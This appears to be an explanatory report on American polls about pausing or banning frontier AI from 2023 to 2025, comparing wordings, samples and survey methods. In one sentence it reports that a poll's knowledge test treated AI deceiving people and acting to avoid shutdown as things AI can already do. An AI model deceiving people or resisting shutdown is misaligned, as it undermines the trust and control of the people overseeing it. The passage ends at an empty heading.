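# Public opinion polls on pausing or banning frontier AI, 2023 to 2025

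## What did the polls ask, and who ran them?

Since the spring of 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether AI companies should pause, slow or give up work on their most advanced systems, often called frontier AI. Most of the questions are based on two short public documents from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. The pause letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training their largest models for at least six months. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. Pollsters had to condense each document to a sentence or two, and different pollsters kept different parts.

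### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop immediately, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. Training is the long, expensive computation that produces a model. Outsiders had to be able to verify the pause, and if the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium." Meanwhile, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check them.

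Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed how narrow the demand was. FLI did not want to halt AI research in general or take existing products off the market, and it expected the pause to bind only a "very small pool of actors." It answered the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computing power. It also admitted that the governance measures it had in mind would take longer than six months.

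By 29 March, Fortune (2023) had counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. Several poll questions mention "more than 1,000 technology leaders", a figure that evidently comes from that early count.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence with a short preamble. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. FLI launched the statement with a poll on 22 October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). The statement specifies no end date, no enforcer, and no test for when a project starts to count as developing superintelligence.

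The letter would have stopped identifiable work at a handful of companies in 2023, while people still argue over what the statement would stop. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reads it narrowly, as saying that under present conditions nobody should build anything that might plausibly be a superintelligence. He argues that if the critics are right that superintelligence is years away, a reasonable version of the rule would barely affect AI development in the meantime. He also recounts the objections of the policy analyst Dean Ball, who could not see how existing research would continue under an "until proven safe" rule and thought that worldwide enforcement would need a dangerously powerful global body. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, answered that people were right to demand a ban on child labor before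 anyone had defined "child" or "labor."

The signatories disagree about whether they signed a ban. FLI's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its website carries under a later date, quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He denied that the statement was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. A poll respondent who considers the idea for half a minute could read it either way.

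### The polls and their sponsors

Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) ran the first of the main polls for the British firm Public First, and finished their fieldwork three days before the letter's date. Their report, *What does the public think about AI?*, covered a ban on new AI research along with several other policies. On 3 April, the polling company YouGov (2023) responded to the letter by asking more than 20,000 adults about a six-month pause. A week later, after complaints that the question had cited only one side, YouGov asked a new sample in three different wordings.

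Rethink Priorities, a think tank, paid for its own survey that month. Elsey and Moss (2023) intended the survey, reported in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, partly to check whether YouGov's result held under more neutral wording. The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard nonhuman minds, runs a recurring survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a one-time supplement to AIMS that repeated YouGov's pause question and added questions about several outright bans.

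In July 2023 the new AI Policy Institute commissioned YouGov to run the first of many surveys, and announced both the survey and its own launch in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. In 2025 the survey firm Verasight asked about a pause in a study it paid for itself, summarized in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. Bryson Gillette, which did the fieldwork for the Future of Life Institute's own 2025 poll, reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), and the institute published a shorter account for the public, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

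| Fieldwork | Sponsor | Fieldwork firm or panel | Population | Sample | Proposal tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–19 March 2023 | Public First | Public First | US adults | 2,052 | Ban on new research into AI |
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | YouGov | US adults | 20,810 | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development |
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov | YouGov | US adult citizens | 1,000 | The same pause, in three wordings |
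| 14 April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Prolific | US adults | 2,444 | Pause on certain kinds of AI research |
| May–July 2023 | Sentience Institute | Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other panels | US adults | 1,099 | Six-month pause; bans on smarter-than-human AI and on the data centers that could train it |
| 18–21 July 2023 | AI Policy Institute | YouGov | US voters | 1,001 | Slowing AI down; a legally enforced pause |
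| 30 July–4 August 2025 | Verasight | Verasight | US adults | 1,509 | Temporary pause until stronger regulations exist |
| 29 September–5 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Bryson Gillette | US adults | 2,000 | Pause until proven safe; never developing superhuman AI |

Two of these sponsors campaign on AI risk. FLI wrote both proposals and used its poll to promote the second. The AI Policy Institute said at its launch that it would use polling to "pressure lawmakers to take action," and that the field lacked an organization to "both gauge and shape public opinion." AI Impacts' catalog *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated into 2024) calls the institute a "pro-caution advocacy organization." The catalog also warns that Public First and Rethink Priorities may have an agenda, and that Rethink Priorities might decide whether to release a survey after seeing the results. Rethink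 Priorities describes itself as independent and nonpartisan.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, a news report on the statement and the poll, discloses that FLI is a donor to the site's publisher. An advocacy group can run a sound survey, but it chooses the questions and decides which answer goes in the headline.

### From a panel to a national figure

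All of these polls ran online, and most of them drew on opt-in panels of people who have signed up to take surveys. Respondents are paid little; Elsey and Moss gave theirs about 93 cents for a five-minute questionnaire. To avoid attracting people with a special interest in AI, they advertised it only as a survey about current attitudes. They also dropped anyone who failed an attention check. Verasight recruits more broadly, using randomly chosen postal addresses and text messages as well as targeted online recruitment.

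People who join panels are not a cross-section of the country, and pollsters try to correct for this at two points, the first of which is selection. YouGov uses sample matching, in which it draws a random sample of people from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, then picks panel members who resemble them in age, race, education and other traits.

The second is weighting, which pollsters do after collecting the answers. Suppose that graduates make up half of a sample but only a third of the population. The pollster counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a third, so that the weighted sample matches the population. To weight for several traits at once, pollsters usually use raking, which adjusts for one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them fit. Pollsters choose which traits to correct for, and their records of those choices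 can be inconsistent. Public First (2023) lists race, education and state among the traits in its full tables, but Dupont and colleagues list region and social grade instead in the published report.

The margin of error measures only the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* at one half, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people, 2.2 for 2,000 and 0.7 for YouGov's 20,810. If a pollster repeatedly drew such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within that margin of the true figure. YouGov's test of three wordings had a wider margin for each result, more than five points, because it split the sample into groups of roughly 333 people. Two versions would have to differ by seven or eight points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

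Weighting usually widens the margin of error too, because a sample in which some people count more than others holds less information than its size suggests. Pauketat and colleagues lost almost no information this way, estimating that their 1,099 respondents were equivalent to an unweighted sample of 1,082. Verasight reports a margin of 3.1 points where the formula for an unweighted sample gives 2.5, presumably to allow for weighting. Bryson Gillette reports 2.2 points for 2,000 people, which matches the unweighted formula, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

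The margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample of the whole population, which no opt-in panel provides. Bryson Gillette describes all its respondents as "randomly selected," but it reached them by text message and through a panel, and a random sample of a panel represents only the people on that panel. A sample of 20,810 nearly eliminates chance error but does not reduce any bias in the panel. The margin of error also doesn't account for slanted wording or for answers that people make up on the spot.

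Elsey and Moss tested for one likely bias, which is that online polls miss people who never use the internet. About 7% of American adults were in that group in 2021, according to the Pew Research Center. When Elsey and Moss reweighted their sample by how often people go online, their estimates hardly changed. They still concede that nobody can correct for every bias in who takes part.

Their main estimates come from a more elaborate method than ordinary weighting, called multilevel regression with poststratification. It has three steps:

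1. Use the survey to model how the answer varies with age, sex, race, education, income, party and state. Where the sample has only a few people of some kind, the model leans on the pattern among everyone else, so that a handful of odd answers cannot swing the result.
2. Look up how many adults in the real population have each combination of those traits. Elsey and Moss took the counts from the American Community Survey. It has no data on party, so they estimated that part from a large election study.
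3. Predict the answer for each combination, then average the predictions, giving each one the weight of its real numbers.

If a country had only two kinds of people, 60 million with predicted support of 50% and 40 million with predicted support of 60%, the national estimate would be 54%, even if most of the survey's respondents were of the second kind. The method cannot correct for a trait that the modelers left out.

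### Five features of a question

Two pollsters can both report on "a pause" after asking about quite different things. Comparisons between their polls depend on five features of the question: what would stop, for how long, who would enforce it, which arguments respondents read, and which answers they can choose.

The polls differed in what they proposed to stop. FLI's letter covered the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, but YouGov asked about "some kinds of AI development," which respondents could interpret in many ways. Public First's proposal was far broader, a ban on new research into AI. Pauketat and colleagues asked about AI "smarter than humans," and separately about data centers big enough to train it. FLI's 2025 poll asked about expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI, which would "significantly exceed the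 best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks."

Length varies just as much. A six-month pause is definite and fairly short. Verasight's pause was "temporary" but would last until stronger regulations were in place. FLI's would last until someone had proved the technology safe, which might take decades or never happen; this report calls that a "halt until safe". A ban with no condition attached would be permanent.

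Most of the questions don't specify who would enforce a pause or ban. YouGov's respondents could imagine either a voluntary agreement among companies or a federal agency forcing them to stop, and Elsey and Moss suspected that some of their respondents had a self-imposed pause in mind. The AI Policy Institute specified a "legally enforced pause" in one question, and Pauketat and colleagues asked about a global data-center ban.

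The polls also differed in what people read before answering. YouGov's original question opened with the thousand technology leaders and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity," and gave no opposing argument. A balanced wording gives an argument from each side, as YouGov's later version did by adding the critics' reply that AI research could "create enormous social and economic benefits." Elsey and Moss also changed the thousand leaders to "some," in case the number nudged people toward yes. FLI's respondents read much more: a description of each kind of AI, a note that proponents and critics disagree, and lists of benefits and risks to rate.

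Finally, the polls differed in the answers they offered. Most pause questions are rating items, which ask for support or opposition to one proposal on its own, such as "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development." A respondent can support both a pause and continued, regulated development without having to choose between them. Forced-choice questions require respondents to pick one option. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and a call to develop and deploy it more quickly. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) relies on similar choices between rival policies. FLI's poll used both formats. People rated several approaches individually and also chose one position on a scale from never developing the technology to developing it as fast as possible.

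Statements to agree or disagree with are also prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Pauketat and colleagues partly checked for this by showing the same people both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same statement beginning "I oppose." They calculated agreement with the bans only among people who had an opinion, but support for the six-month pause among all respondents. The first method produces a higher figure from the same answers whenever anyone is undecided.

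## How many Americans supported a pause in 2023, and did the wording matter?

In every 2023 poll that reported both figures, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more, but their share ranged from 49% to 69%. Differences in what pollsters told respondents before asking explain less of that range than one might expect. The same wording drew 69% support in one YouGov sample and 61% in another a week later, a larger gap than YouGov or the Sentience Institute found by changing the arguments within a single survey. Changing the proposal itself or the answer options had much larger effects.

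### YouGov's question in three wordings

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults its original question, which cited the thousand technology leaders but no critics. Of these adults, 41% strongly supported a six-month pause and 28% somewhat supported it, while 9% somewhat opposed it and 4% strongly opposed it. The other 18% were not sure. People usually quote the combined figures, 69% in support and 13% opposed.

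To find out how much the one-sided wording mattered, YouGov ran a split-sample test, an experiment that randomly gives respondents different wordings of one question. Between 7 and 11 April, YouGov divided 1,000 adult citizens among three versions. The bare version, which simply asked about a six-month pause, drew 57% support and 22% opposition. The original wording drew 61% and 19%. The balanced version, which added the critics' reply, drew 60% and 20%. (YouGov's own tables differ from its article by a point in places, so some writers give 58% for the bare version.)

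YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here." Its sample was too small to show that. When two separate groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people give an answer in shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂).

With about 333 people per wording and shares of 57% and 61%, the margin of error on the four-point difference is 7.5 points. Mentioning the letter could therefore have done anything from lowering support by 3.5 points to raising it by 11.5. Adding the critics could have done anything from lowering support by eight points to raising it by six.

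Weighting weakens the comparison further because it widens the margin of error. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a June survey of 2,000 people, reports a margin of 2.6 points after accounting for weighting; the simple formula gives 2.2. A similar adjustment would widen the 7.5-point margin to nearly nine points.

If citing the letter raised support by four points, a test of this size had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting it. YouGov would have needed about 2,400 people per wording for a four-in-five chance. It polled 20,810 people on 3 April, and if it had split them evenly among three wordings, the margin of error on each comparison would have been under two points.

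Mentioning the thousand technology leaders did not create the majority, since people who read nothing about them still favored a pause by 35 points. YouGov also found that frequent users of AI tools were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause under all three wordings. They were also more likely to oppose one, because fewer of them were unsure.

### The same words, eight points apart

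Support for a pause under the original wording fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% in the test. The margin of error on that difference is about 5.3 points, or a little over six after allowing for weighting, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. At least four things other than the wording had changed between the two polls.

One difference was the date. YouGov points out that its first poll came shortly after the letter's release, and by the second week of April critics had had more time to answer it. But any drop in support must have been over within days of the first poll, because support didn't keep falling as the news faded. The bare question drew 56% support and 20% opposition in June, with 23% unsure, and in late August YouGov found 57% in favor among another 1,000 citizens.

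Strong support rose from 30% in June to 36% in August, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The August poll also asked about 15 potentially worrying uses of AI, which may have contributed to the rise. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) mistakenly reports that 58% "strongly" supported a pause in August. That figure is the sum of the rounded percentages for strong and milder support.

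YouGov also changed the order of the questions. On 3 April it asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than humans, and then asked about the pause. In the test it dropped the intelligence question and asked about the pause after a series of questions on human extinction, with AI as one of nine possible causes. It did this to stop the pause question from influencing answers about extinction, but the extinction questions could then influence answers about the pause. They could have either raised or lowered support, since thinking about extinction might make a pause more attractive, while a list that includes nuclear weapons and world war might make AI look like a lesser problem.

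The difference in who was polled can explain only part of the drop. The first poll covered all adults and the second only citizens, but noncitizens are less than a tenth of American adults. Even if all of them had backed the pause, 61% support among citizens would put support among all adults at only about 65%.

The format also differed. The first poll had three questions and took one day, while the test had a longer questionnaire and took five. Even on one company's panel, people who answer a quick daily question may differ slightly from those who complete a long survey. YouGov changed the date, the order and the format at once, so its results cannot separate their effects.

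The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey repeated YouGov's original wording between May and July and found 69.1% support for a pause. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The researchers ran the main questionnaire in 2021 and again in spring 2023, then added the 111-question supplement that contains the pause items. They recruited new respondents for each wave, balanced them against census figures, and removed anyone who failed an attention check. Most AIMS items are statements with six degrees of agreement and a "no opinion" box, but for the pause the researchers copied YouGov's five answers, including "not sure."

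Anthis and colleagues note that their 69.1% closely matches YouGov's 69%, but that is YouGov's higher figure. The AIMS result is eight points above that of the April test, which used the same words. AIMS also ran higher than YouGov on the other two questions it borrowed. In AIMS, 51.5% of respondents were concerned that AI might end the human race, against 46% in YouGov's poll, and about 70% thought AI would surpass human intelligence or already had, against 63%. If AIMS tends to produce more worried answers, perhaps because the rest of the survey is about AI and its dangers, support for a pause might have fallen slightly since April despite the matching figures. Anthis and colleagues concede that merely running a survey on AI can suggest to people that they ought to take it seriously.

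### Hearing only from the critics

AIMS also asked a version of the pause question that gave only an argument against the pause, and 65.9% of all respondents still supported it. The full question, which Pauketat and colleagues print in their appendix, said that critics of the letter expected AI research to bring enormous social and economic benefits, then asked whether respondents would support or oppose a six-month pause. Anthis and colleagues report the 65.9% as support for the "reversed version", which could be misread as agreement with the critics and a contradiction of the 69.1%.

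This is a tougher test than YouGov's balanced wording, which still opened with the thousand leaders and their fears. Support fell about three points when a case against the pause replaced the case for it. But the researchers describe no random split, so the same people apparently answered both versions, and someone who has just backed a pause may back it again to be consistent. Support might have been lower among people who saw only the critics' version. Even so, there is little evidence in either survey that a sentence of argument changes many people's answers.

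### Why Rethink Priorities found only 51%

On 14 April, three days after YouGov finished its test, Elsey and Moss asked much the same question for Rethink Priorities and found noticeably less support. From 2,444 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, they estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. They suggest that their "somewhat more neutral framing" may explain the lower support. Their question mentioned "some" leaders instead of a thousand, and attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders" instead of critics.

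That could have made some difference, since a disagreement among technology leaders sounds more evenly matched than a thousand leaders against unnamed critics. But YouGov's balanced question also presented both sides, and it drew 60% support. Wording could explain the remaining nine points only if these small differences in presentation mattered far more than the critics' entire argument seems to have mattered in AIMS.

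The answer options also differed. YouGov's respondents could support, oppose or say they were not sure, whereas Elsey and Moss added a neutral middle option. That option gives mild supporters an alternative, which would lower support even if nobody thought differently about AI. But it seems to explain only part of the difference. Support was nine points lower than in YouGov's balanced version, while the share of people who took no side was only four points higher, at 24% against 20%, and opposition was five points higher. Adding a neutral option can reduce opposition but not increase it, yet opposition was higher in this poll than in any of YouGov's pause polls that year.

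The remaining candidate is Prolific, a site that recruits people for surveys. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the AIMS questionnaire to 1,099 people from their usual panels and 1,510 from Prolific, using the site's "Representative Sample" option (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. The Prolific group saw AI as less of a threat. In that group, 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI (AI that can have good or bad experiences), compared with 66% of the usual sample, which matched the census more closely.

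Those percentages exclude people with no opinion, so they should be compared with support among people who took a side on the pause. That support was 67% in Elsey and Moss's poll and 75% under YouGov's balanced wording. The gap is eight points, compared with nine between the AIMS samples.

Elsey and Moss adjusted their sample to match the population, but the later comparison gives reason to doubt that this was enough. Prolific users had far more experience of AI (64% had held a conversation with one, against 29% in the other sample) and were more educated and less religious. Yet the demographic traits and AI experience in Pauketat and colleagues' model explained only about 8% of the gap between the samples on their index of caution about AI. Something else distinguishes the people who join Prolific, and Elsey and Moss's adjustment would probably have missed it too. Elsey and Moss saw a hint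 of the same bias in their own data, where people who went online less often tended to be more worried about AI.

The comparison comes from a different question and a later year, and the usual AIMS sample also consists of people who join survey panels. The comparison can show that Prolific produces lower figures, but not that the higher ones are right. Still, Prolific's effect is in the direction needed to explain the gap and large enough to account for nearly all of it. The evidence that wording explains the gap is weaker.

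The exact level of support for a pause is uncertain, but Elsey and Moss found more support than opposition in every demographic group they examined. Support was highest among the oldest respondents. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, but political party made no clear difference.

The table gives the results for all of these questions. Its last column leaves out everyone who was neutral or unsure, which makes polls with different answer options easier to compare.

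| Fieldwork, 2023 | Poll | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | YouGov | For | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| 7–11 April | YouGov | None | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| 7–11 April | YouGov | For | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| 7–11 April | YouGov | For and against | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 14 April | Elsey and Moss | For and against | 51% | 25% | 67% |
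| May–July | Anthis and colleagues | For | 69.1% | Not reported | – |
| May–July | Anthis and colleagues | Against | 65.9% | Not reported | – |
| 1–5 June | YouGov | None | 56% | 20% | 74% |
| Late August | YouGov | None | 57% | 19% | 75% |

### A legally enforced pause

None of these questions included legal enforcement. In July, YouGov asked 1,001 voters on behalf of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research." According to the listing by AI Impacts, 49% were in favor and 25% were against. In the same survey, 72% chose slowing AI down and 12% chose developing it more quickly.

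The same people answered both questions, so neither the sample nor the date can explain the 23-point gap. But the questions differed in several ways besides enforcement, so the gap may not be due to enforcement.

The 72% came from a forced choice between slower and faster, with no option to keep the current pace, so anyone mildly uneasy about AI would pick slower. Respondents asked about a pause could reject it without endorsing faster development. When Public First offered a middle option in March, 33% wanted to slow AI down, 39% wanted to keep the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate. In AIMS, 49% thought the current pace was too fast and 30% thought it was fine.

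A pause is also a stronger measure than a slowdown, whoever enforces it. AIPI's other items show how much the answers moved with the proposal and the format. After short arguments on both sides, 82% said "we should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. Asked to agree or disagree that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed," 62% agreed and 26% did not. (In AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, the institute set the 72% for slowing down against 8% for speeding up, but by AI Impacts' listing that 8% belongs to the question about going slowly and deliberately.)

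The 49% is better compared with YouGov's June question, because the same firm asked about a pause without giving arguments and found 56% in favor and 20% opposed. The seven-point difference in support is larger than chance would normally produce. Legal force may well account for some of it, but AIPI's question also set no six-month limit, covered "advanced artificial intelligence research" rather than "some kinds of AI development," and was put only to voters. AIPI reports that Republicans favored the legally mandated pause by two to one, about the same ratio as voters overall, though they should have been especially reluctant if dislike of government compulsion were the main reason for the difference. None of these pollsters isolated the effect of enforcement, which would require asking random halves of one sample about the same pause, with the words "legally enforced" in only one version.

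## Does support fall when the proposal is a ban, or a halt until AI is safe?

Support depends more on what a ban would cover than on whether the proposal is a pause or a ban. In March 2023, twice as many Americans disliked the idea of banning new AI research as liked it, but by that summer more than six in ten of those with an opinion backed a ban on AI smarter than humans. Halts with no fixed end have been about as popular as six-month pauses. A permanent ban gets much less support when people can choose a halt until AI is safe instead. In 2025, only 30% chose a permanent ban on superhuman AI.

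### Two bans, two majorities

In September 2023, AI Impacts summarized the year's polls as showing that most people supported a pause on some AI development "but not a ban on AI." Public First's result, as listed by AI Impacts, fits that summary: 24% thought "Banning new research into AI" was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one. More people also disliked the idea of increasing government funding for AI research (41%) than liked it (31%). Of the five policies listed, the most popular was a new regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, favored by 50% to 23%.

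The Sentience Institute's AIMS supplement seems to contradict the idea that support falls when the proposal is a ban. The survey, conducted between May and July, found 63% support for banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, and 64% support for a global ban on data centers large enough to train it.

Part of the gap comes from how the surveys calculated their percentages. The AIMS figures exclude respondents with no opinion, while Public First's 24% is a share of all respondents, including the 28% who called the ban neither good nor bad. Excluding that 28% raises support for Public First's ban to 33% and narrows the gap between the two surveys from 39 points to 30. The question formats also differed. AIMS respondents rated their agreement with a statement, a format prone to acquiescence bias.

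The rest of the difference is most likely due to what each ban would stop. A ban on new AI research would stop work on medical scans, translation and the chatbots that people had just started using, while a ban on smarter-than-human AI would take away nothing that anyone had in 2023. Public First also finished its fieldwork before the pause letter started a national argument about AI. But support for a pause didn't grow between April and August, so if the letter changed opinion enough to explain the difference, it did so within days.

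In AIMS, where the same people answered questions about both proposals, 69% of all respondents supported a six-month pause, and 63% of those with an opinion supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. If one respondent in ten had no opinion on the ban, 57% of the whole sample supported it, about 12 points below the pause. So support was probably lower for the ban, though still above half.

It's less clear that respondents were judging these bans in particular. Of the same respondents, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, 71% supported a global ban on AI-enhanced humans and 72% supported one on robot-human hybrids. The Sentience Institute suggests that people may be reacting to advanced AI in general. It also says it doesn't know what they pictured, since an "AI-enhanced human" could be someone with a hearing aid that uses AI. Every ban on the list got between 63% and 72% support, which is better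 evidence of broad wariness than of support for any one law.

A third 2023 result often quoted alongside these comes from a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters, conducted for the AI Policy Institute from 2 to 6 September. It found that 63% wanted regulation to aim at preventing superintelligence, but a voter could share that goal while preferring strict licensing to a ban. The institute's press release, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, omits this result but reports that 67% thought the power of AI models should be restricted.

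### "Never" and "not until it is safe"

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey let people choose between a permanent ban and a conditional halt. Bryson Gillette first asked respondents to rate seven benefits of expert-level AI as reasons to develop it and six risks as reasons not to. Respondents then rated six benefits and six risks of superhuman AI in the same way. After giving these ratings, they said how each kind of AI should be developed.

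The lists of reasons for and against were about equal in length, and respondents took both seriously. For expert-level AI, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop it. For superhuman AI, 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. But respondents also read in the description of superhuman AI that many researchers expect it to follow expert-level AI quickly, perhaps within weeks, which may have made them more cautious.

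| How should it be developed? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Total for a ban or a halt | 57% | 64% |
| "Ambiguous," in the pollster's term | 22% | 16% |
| "Bought in" to development under current conditions | 17% | 16% |

The same people answered about both expert-level and superhuman AI, so differences between samples can't explain the contrast. Total support for a ban or a halt was only 7 points higher for superhuman AI, but the share answering "never" was 13 points higher.

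For superhuman AI, neither a permanent ban nor a conditional halt had a majority on its own in the FLI survey. A permanent ban could get more support than the 30% who chose it, because people who chose a conditional halt might well prefer a ban to development starting now. AIMS had no conditional option, so many of them would presumably have agreed with the ban there. That may be why the 63% in AIMS is so close to FLI's combined 64%, though the two surveys were two years apart and counted undecided people differently.

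FLI and its supporters have tended to treat the two answers as one. In the press release for the superintelligence statement, Hardin says 64% think superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe, although nearly half of them had said it should never be built. Mowshowitz reports that 64% agreed with the statement, but the statement also requires strong public support, which the poll's answers did not include. Someone who wants a permanent ban might sign the statement as the best available option, or might object that it allows the ban to be lifted.

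The condition also matters to critics. Dean Ball, who objected to the "until proven safe" rule, told other commentators that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the clause was probably meant as a concession to people like Ball. Among the public, 34% chose the conditional answer, and the majority in favor depended on those responses.

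People who knew more about AI were more likely to want a ban or a halt. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers wanted to stop or delay superhuman AI, against 49% of low scorers. Part of that gap came from the test itself, because respondents gained points for being aware of dangers, namely that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were, if anything, more open to development.

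### The other 64%

FLI's survey produced a second figure of 64% that is easy to confuse with the first. In a separate set of rating items, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI in general until it is proven safe. Only 57% chose a ban or a halt for expert-level AI, so at least 7% of respondents supported the immediate pause but chose something milder for expert-level AI.

Many respondents supported more than one approach. The Future of Life Institute reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both. They could have meant a pause now and slow development later. The answers from people who work in AI or machine learning are harder to reconcile: 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was the most popular approach, so at least a few must have supported both.

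Asking people to rate each policy separately shows which policies they would accept, but not which one they would pick. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute offered voters four approaches, from pausing AI to leaving companies alone. The institute's release, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, states that the question "forced voters to choose" between them. But it gives 80% for mandatory safety measures and 24% for self-regulation, which adds up to 104%, so either some voters endorsed both or the figures come from separate ratings. In June 2026 the institute did make voters choose between two policies at a time. They preferred safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

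### Do 95% of Americans reject a race?

At the launch of the superintelligence statement, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He evidently counted everyone except the 5% who thought superhuman AI should be developed "as quickly as possible." That 95% includes many people who were not calling for a halt. Bryson Gillette counted 16% of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI, meaning they wanted companies to develop it either as quickly as possible or through normal business processes. Excluding the 5%, about 11% favored normal business processes. Another 16% were "ambiguous," and about 4% fit none of the three groups.

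(The pollster's own summary puts the "bought in" share for expert-level AI at just under one in ten, while its detailed slides have 17%. On the lower figure, fewer people were content with normal business.)

The Future of Life Institute also describes the 5% as supporters of the "status quo of fast, unregulated development." Someone who thought companies were already developing AI through normal business processes would have chosen that answer to endorse the status quo.

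More than 5% of adults supported unrestricted development when it was a rating item. Low scorers on the knowledge test made up 15% of the sample, and 39% of them were in favor, which alone amounts to about 6% of all adults. Support was also 39% among daily AI users and technology workers, and 46% among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge. These were among the groups most likely to support it, so the figure for all adults was presumably below 39%.

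Other polls support a weaker version of Tegmark's claim, that few people want AI developed quickly regardless of the risks. Gallup found that 9% of Americans wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules on safety and data security. TIME reported an AI Policy Institute poll in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to rushing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But 79% in Gallup's poll said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Presumably many of them would rather not race but would be unhappy if the United States fell behind.

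### A pause until the rules catch up

In the summer of 2025, Verasight told respondents that "some experts" wanted to halt work on AI that beats people at most tasks until regulation was stronger. A legislature could meet that condition. Of the 1,509 adults who answered, 67% favored the idea (36% strongly and 31% somewhat), 16% opposed it, and 17% were not sure. Among those with an opinion, four in five were in favor.

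Support for Verasight's pause, which Congress could end within a year, was only three points higher than for FLI's immediate pause, a difference that chance could easily produce. If voters cared a lot about the length of a halt, the gap should have been much larger. FLI also let respondents say that they neither supported nor opposed the pause, which Verasight didn't, and this would tend to lower FLI's figure.

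Perhaps respondents don't think much about how a condition would be met. "Until stronger regulations are in place" and "until proven safe" both sound like ordinary caution, and neither question mentioned that the wait might be long. Verasight's question also cited experts in favor of the pause and nobody against it. As with the pause polls of 2023, it's hard to tell how much that affected the answers.

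### Forbidding and not allowing

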